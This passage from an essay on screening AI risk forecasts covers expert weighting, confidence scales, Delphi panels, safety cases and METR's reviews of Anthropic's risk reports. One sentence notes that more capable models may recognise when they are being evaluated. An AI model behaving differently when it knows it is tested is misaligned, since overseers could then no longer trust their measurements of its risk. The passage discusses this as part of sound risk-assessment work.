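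The weights can also depend heavily on which questions the analyst chooses. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues set the weights repeatedly, using a different 13 of the 16 test questions each time. Eight of the 20 experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight had shares ranging from none of the weight to all of it.

The score also treats the test questions as independent, as Calleo points out, but outcomes in AI tend to be correlated. Suppose that unexpectedly fast progress leaves the true answers to ten questions split 0, 2, 4, 4 across an expert's four ranges. She scores about 0.006 and loses all her weight. If the ten questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, a simple correction halves T, and her score rises to about 0.10. In Calleo's simulations, the standard score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have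 rejected 5%. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions is worth more than about 15 independent ones.

### Reporting support separately from probability

A combined probability doesn't show how well anyone can defend it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* with a weather forecaster who predicts a sunny day. If such predictions have been wrong one time in 20, listeners can be 95% confident in the next one. The 95% describes the forecasting process, not the weather, so a figure like it can accompany any forecast, including a probability.

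For this reason, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate scales for confidence and probability. Its authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use these ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. They express probability with terms such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very unlikely" for at most 10%. They generally use these terms only for findings in which they have high confidence, and note any exceptions.

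Intelligence Community Directive 203, the standard that US intelligence agencies follow, also separates confidence from probability. It forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Its probability terms have different meanings from the climate panel's. "Very unlikely" in the directive means 5% to 20%, so an official who reads both kinds of report needs to see the numbers.

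Under the intelligence standard, a screener could report Hubinger's forecast like this:

*Without proper safeguards, AI is very unlikely (somewhat above 10%) to cause human extinction by September 2036. Confidence in this estimate is low, because it is one expert's judgment and no past cases or tested model support it.*

Another reason to print the number is that "very unlikely" sounds reassuring, though newspapers reported the forecast as an alarm. Low confidence means that good evidence could move the estimate a long way in either direction, perhaps to 1% or 40%, not that the true risk is lower than 10%. On the climate panel's scale, the evidence is limited and agreement is low, so the panel would probably give no probability term.

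By contrast, a screener could have high confidence that METR's 50% time horizon is very likely to at least double during 2027, provided METR's tasks remain hard enough to measure the change. Horizons have doubled about every seven months or faster since 2019, and several analyses of the data agree on the recent pace.

Sarma and colleagues rate several kinds of evidence about AGI by how well supported they are. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust, along with the shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate the continuation of scaling laws, which describe how AI's performance improves with more computing power and data, as medium, and any specific date for AGI as low. The rating for the shift in forecasts seems too generous, since many of those forecasts drew on the same sources. But the ratings at least discourage readers from trusting a date as much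 as the spending figures behind it.

### Expert panels and safety cases for AI

Most structured panels on AI use some version of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. Panelists answer anonymously in rounds, and between rounds a facilitator circulates a summary of their estimates and reasons. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful member to sway the others. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), three rounds usually take three to four months.

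Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. In later rounds, they saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them. Their own earlier answers were already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

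The organisers declared consensus about who was vulnerable or responsible only if more than 60% of the answers matched the median and at least 90% were within one point of it on a five-point scale. They applied no such rule to the probabilities of harm and reported averages instead. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so those averages hide the largest disagreements. A screener should check the full spread of answers, which the organisers have published.

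*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Delphi called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) for detailed risk models. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then answer again. For each quantity, they give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. A typical question gives the hardest programming task an AI can do, and the experts estimate how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware with that AI. One risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

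Murray and colleagues also tested whether a reviewer was paying attention. They asked a cybersecurity expert to check twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. The expert objected to all three. Other panels could easily copy this test, although one reviewer's success is weak evidence about reviewers in general.

Because experts are scarce, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels of five simulated experts the results of several AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to predict another agent's result. The predictions of the two leading models had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the actual results and were off by about five percentage points on average. But the true result fell within the panelists' plausible ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. If a human expert's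 90% ranges were right that rarely, Cooke's method would soon give her estimates much less weight.

Predicting one test result from many similar ones is also much easier than estimating the risk of an attack that has never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that an AI used to estimate the danger from AI is assessing systems like itself, and that more capable models may come to recognise when they are taking part in an evaluation.

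*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to panels of language models and finds that they give the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Simple averages did well when all the models were good, but worse when the panel included unreliable ones. This is encouraging for Cooke's method, but it concerns subjects where researchers can look up the right answers. The panels run by Saeri and by Murray do not use scores like Cooke's to weight their human experts.

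Developers could also use weighted estimates in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case that had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, they would have had only about 70% confidence in the conclusion. They assumed that the components were independent, and separate arguments for the same claim would make the target easier to reach. But an expert panel can seldom justify 99.3% confidence in a judgment about how criminals will behave, whatever weights it uses.

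### Finding test questions for AI

The main obstacle to weighting AI experts by performance is finding suitable test questions. The questions have to resolve soon, and doing well on them has to predict doing well on the real question. Cooke and colleagues advise analysts to imagine the experiment that would answer the real question if anyone could run it, then look for similar unpublished measurements. This takes thorough knowledge of the subject even in established fields, and Hanea and Nane describe the method as fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

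AI companies and evaluators have plenty of unpublished measurements, but these resemble some forecasts much more closely than others.

| Real question | Possible test questions | Is skill likely to carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 80% time horizon in a year | Unpublished results for new models | Probably, if the questions cover several years or kinds of task |
| Losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks in two years | Insurers' latest unpublished claims | Partly, because attackers and defenders adapt |
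| How much AI helps a beginner with biological work | Finished but unpublished trials of separate laboratory tasks | For those tasks, but not for a whole attack |
| The date of AGI | Next year's test scores and revenue | Unknown |
| Human extinction caused by AI | None that closely resemble it | No basis for saying |

For the last two rows, nobody has shown that short-term forecasting skill carries over, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers against superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about existential risk. Weighting participants by that accuracy would therefore probably have changed their average estimate of extinction risk very little, while making it depend on fewer people.

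Organisers could find out how far skill carries over to later deadlines by asking the same people questions with different deadlines. If the best forecasters for 2027 are also the best for 2029 and 2032, performance weights will be easier to defend for dates further ahead. The questions should cover several subjects, such as test scores, accidents, jobs and laws, so that one year of surprisingly fast progress doesn't determine most of the results.

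Until then, a screener can use performance weights for capability forecasts over the next year or two if the panel has answered at least ten reasonably varied test questions. For AGI and extinction, she should ask every expert for a range or a full set of probabilities, weight the answers equally unless their support clearly differs, and show the results of more than one averaging rule. The three estimates at the start of this section average to 1.3% or 7.0%, depending on the rule. If a policy makes sense at both figures, the choice of rule doesn't affect the decision. If it makes sense only at 7.0%, the decision depends on the expert who said 20%, and she should re-examine that expert's reasons.

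## How reliable screening is and who should do it

Screening helps a reader only if well-supported forecasts tend to be more accurate and reviewers can recognise good support. Researchers can test both assumptions in forecasting tournaments, where thousands of people give probabilities and explain them in writing, and the outcomes later become known.

### Whether better reasoning goes with better forecasts

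Karvetski and colleagues used their program to detect comparison classes in forecasters' explanations for two sets of forecasts. The first set came from 485 people recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs. In that set, the correlation between using comparison classes and accuracy was 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.32 in the second set, which came from tournaments that included superforecasters. Weighing opposing considerations correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at 0.20 in the first set and 0.28 in the second.

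A forecaster's choice of words is a less dependable sign. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* found that the better forecasters on a prediction forum wrote more tentatively and quoted more sources. When Karvetski and colleagues looked for the same signs, tentative wording was associated with accuracy only in their first set of forecasts, and quotation only in their second. Screeners therefore shouldn't give an expert credit for tentative wording.

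These correlations could arise because able people happen to use comparison classes, so trials of training are better evidence. During the tournaments of 2011 to 2015, the organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to training based on a ten-point checklist that began with comparison classes. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. The trial tested all ten points together, so it can't show how much of the gain came from comparison classes. Forecasters who reported more frequent use of comparison classes did better, but such reports are unreliable. In the last year of the tournaments, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. These ticks correlated only 0.15 with accuracy, compared with 0.33 for the program's analysis of what the same people wrote. A screener should therefore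 look for the actual cases and ignore a statement that the author "considered base rates".

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested many more features of reasoning, sixty in all, including oversimplification, statistical reasoning and extreme confidence. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, score 55,463 explanations from 0 to 2 on each feature. They used the outcomes of other forecasts to weight the features, and combined the sixty scores into one. They also had human ratings for some of the explanations and for a second set of forecasts from 2025.

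The correlations they report are easier to interpret as a choice between two forecasts. If scores and accuracy follow bell curves with a correlation of r, a reviewer who always picks the higher score will pick the more accurate forecast with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which gives the results below. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the reviewer goes by | Picks the better forecast | Picks the better forecaster |
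|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 54% | 75% |
| AI's scores, same seasons | 55% | 69% |
| AI's scores, final season | 57% | 67% |
| People's ratings of the same explanations | 52% | 63% |
| AI's scores, 2025 forecasts | 55% | 65% |
| People's ratings, 2025 forecasts | 56% | 61% |

One explanation hardly helps anyone choose between two forecasts, because luck has so much effect on a single outcome. Several explanations by the same person are much more informative, and past accuracy is better still. (The measure of past accuracy also rewarded people for answering more questions, so some of its advantage may come from persistence.)

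Reading explanations is most useful for finding the worst forecasts. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by AI score, Brier scores in the lowest group were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's. In the third-lowest group they were 0.04 worse, and above that they improved very little. Human ratings showed a similar but weaker pattern. This supports excluding estimates with very poor reasoning, but it's also a reason not to give one remaining expert twice another's weight just because her report reads better.

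None of this evidence comes from forecasts of AGI or extinction. The tournament questions were mostly short-term political ones, and half the explanations had 35 words or fewer. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* explains that they are so short because few people can spend ten hours on each of the 30 or more questions in a typical tournament. The patterns that help reviewers spot a careless paragraph about an election may not help them find the weak step in a long report like Carlsmith's.

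Evidence about long-range forecasts is scarce in any field. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for periods of 5, 10 and 25 years. Even within world politics, the value of expertise depended on the subject. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

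### The costs of the two errors

A stricter reviewer accepts fewer unsound estimates but also rejects more sound ones. Suppose that 20 of 100 published estimates are sound, and that a reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. She will accept 16 of each, so half of the estimates she accepts will be unsound even though she judges four out of five correctly.

How strict she should be depends on how much harm each error does. If accepting a bad estimate does harm *a* and rejecting a good one does harm *b*, she should accept an estimate when the chance that it is sound exceeds a/(a + b). The values in this table are invented.

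| Decision | Cost of accepting a bad estimate | Cost of rejecting a good one | Accept if the chance that it is sound exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A judge lets a jury hear it | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A regulator makes companies report accidents | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| A regulator bans a type of AI model | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| A researcher spends a month testing it | 1 | 4 | 20% |

The "more likely than not" standard in American courts in effect gives equal weight to two errors, admitting a bad estimate and excluding a good one. A bad estimate can mislead the jury, but excluding a good one can end a case before trial, which is why the Second Circuit warned judges against screening too zealously. A researcher can be more lenient, because she will probably discover a bad estimate when she tests it, while a good one that she rejects may never be reconsidered.

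The harms from a regulator's errors are the hardest to agree on. If rejecting a sound warning could lead to a catastrophe, the harm in the third row might be 100 instead of 1, and the ban would be justified at a 4% chance that the warning is sound. Two officials can therefore agree on how well an estimate is supported and still disagree about whether to act on it. A screener should report the quality of the support and leave the threshold for acting to the official. If she lowers her standards because the stakes are high, and the official then lowers the threshold for the same reason, they have counted the stakes twice.

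### How reviewers go wrong

People look harder for faults in conclusions they dislike. In 1977, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers versions of a paper that described the same procedure but reported different results. The reviewers were much harsher when the results contradicted their own theoretical views. Someone who expects AI progress to stall could easily do the same by checking every assumption in a forecast of AGI by 2030 but accepting a forecast of 2060 after reading only its summary.

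Reviewers also reward the appearance of rigour. In the final season of the tournament that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues analysed, forecasters rated how useful 5,190 of the explanations were. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of length, although length had almost nothing to do with accuracy. They gave a lot of credit for facts, but extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a poor forecast, made almost no difference to their ratings after controlling for the other features. The comparison with the AI's scores is a little unfair to the raters, because a mismatch between the probability and the reasons was one of the most useful warning signs, and only the AI could see the forecaster's probability.

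Forecasters who know reviewers' criteria can meet them without forecasting any better. The tournament's organisers told some participants that they would be judged on how well their explanations followed the training checklist. Karvetski and colleagues estimate that telling them this added about 21 words to each explanation and improved accuracy by 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training and 0.18 for working in a team. These estimates include only people who had explained at least ten forecasts, so the groups may no longer have been comparable. Anyone who publishes a checklist for AI forecasts, including one based on court rulings, should expect longer reports that satisfy it.

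Reviewers also often disagree. Pairs of raters agreed only 69% of the time on whether an explanation deserved more than three points out of five, even though they were experienced forecasters who already shared a checklist, the usual remedy for disagreement. Adding reviewers reduces only random disagreement. Each explanation had about eleven ratings, but their average still barely predicted accuracy, because most raters preferred long explanations and averaging doesn't remove a shared preference.

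Narrower criteria would probably help more, because the answer to "Does the author list the cases in the comparison class?" depends less on the reader's taste than the answer to "How rigorous is this?" does. Two AI models that scored the sixty patterns agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, though people may agree less often than similar models do.

Blind review can reduce the effect of a reviewer's own views if done in two steps. She first reads the reasons with the author's name and the final number removed, and writes down the range of probabilities they support. Then she sees the number and compares it with her range. If she wrote "1% to 10%" and the author says 60%, either the author has left out a step or she has missed one. She will recognise the author of a famous forecast anyway, so someone whose expectations are the opposite of hers should review it too.

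The forecaster should then be able to reply in writing. The exchange over *AI 2027* corrected mistakes by both the forecasters and their critic. A reply is most useful when the reviewer has quoted the claim, identified the missing step and said what evidence would supply it, because the forecaster can then answer or concede each objection.

Finally, an office that screens forecasts should keep the ones it rejects and follow them up too. Otherwise it will discover the bad forecasts it accepted but never the good ones it rejected, and its reviewers will gradually become too strict.

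### Outside review

Influential forecasts should be reviewed by people who have no stake in them. Sarma and colleagues call for independent tests of the models that shape expectations and investment in AI, as demanding as those for climate and economic models. Testers would challenge the main assumptions, publish how the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with events as they happen. The RAND report proposes spreading this work among universities, civil society, governments and international partnerships to keep it independent and ongoing. The report also illustrates the need for outside checks, because language models wrote most of its first draft, and neither the human authors nor RAND's own quality review caught a wrong definition in one chapter's account of the largest survey of AI researchers.

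Outsiders could test the *AI 2027* model because its code was public. They can't test an AI company's claims about its own research in the same way, because those claims rely on confidential data. METR's reviews of Anthropic show that an evaluator can learn a lot if the company gives it access, but that little of what it learns may reach the public.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR could reach this conclusion without claiming that the risk was high. Its evaluators had also seen unpublished material, including the questions in a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence, and found faults in the survey.

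The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had read only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, though it did neither.

METR had much more access for the reviews of November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, the equivalent of two and a half people full time, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

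METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before came largely from Anthropic's own index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts it at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only one way of analysing the data. According to Bot Mutiny, other ways gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

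METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress, because the work would take about half as long if AI made 55% of it 12 times as fast and didn't speed up the rest. But the 12-fold figure came from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help.

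A reader can check only part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different reviewer might have read it differently.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader can't check |
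|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast | Scores of released models, and the range of estimates | Scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't test |
| AI's help caused most of the acceleration | The reasons that METR could publish | Whether the redacted evidence fits another cause better |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight | Only that METR reached this conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted |

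The first conclusion depends partly on the unreleased models. Zvi writes that including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that METR's own team disagreed on some points and that the redactions limited how precisely METR could report its estimates. A screener can accept that Anthropic's measured progress has sped up, treat "twice" as the middle of a wide range, and treat the statement about bottlenecks as a report from someone who saw the evidence.

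Access was still valuable, because METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2, and that the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

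Anthropic has a serious argument for the redactions. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worries METR. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, but its agreement adds little independent support because it supplied the data.

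The argument for secrecy applies much less to a second confidential review than to publication. On 4 December 2026, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity doesn't prevent the company from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Members of parliament would need technical advisers to make use of the report, but those advisers could test whether METR's interpretation is the most plausible one without revealing anything to competitors. The committee also wants a new regulator with legal power to demand independent verification of safety claims, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The company would then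 no longer decide who may check its evidence.

### AI as the reviewer

Few people have the knowledge and time to review forecasts thoroughly, so offices will be tempted to give the work to AI. Karvetski and colleagues tested this in their study of sixty patterns using GPT-4o, an older model, and the results are fairly encouraging. The AI's scores predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than human ratings did in the first set of forecasts and slightly worse in the second. They predicted forecasters' overall accuracy better in both sets, though in the first the difference could have been chance. GPT-4o might have learned the outcomes of the 2011 to 2015 events in training, but not the answers to the 2025 questions, which were settled after its training data ended. Even so, the correlation between its scores and the accuracy of single forecasts fell only from 0.19 to 0.16. Scoring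 all 55,463 explanations cost about $400.

The method probably helped. GPT-4o answered sixty narrow questions rather than deciding which forecast was best, and the researchers used a few hundred settled tournament questions to learn how much weight to give each answer. Forecasts of AGI have no outcomes yet, so a screener would have to use weights from short-term questions without knowing whether they still apply.

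The scores also depend on how the model is prompted. When the researchers had GPT-4o judge each pattern separately instead of all sixty together, it gave the same score only 60% of the time. Forecasters can now have a language model write an explanation that displays every approved pattern, which would make the scores less informative than they were for people who wrote their own.

An office could still use AI for a first pass, to flag reports that name no cases, express certainty without evidence or give a number that their reasons don't support. A person should then check every flagged report before excluding it, along with a random sample of the others to find out what the AI misses. Someone who knows the field has to judge the steps in the reasoning. AI can detect that a forecaster moves from METR's tasks to hospital work in a single sentence, but deciding whether that step is justified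 requires knowing what hospital staff do.
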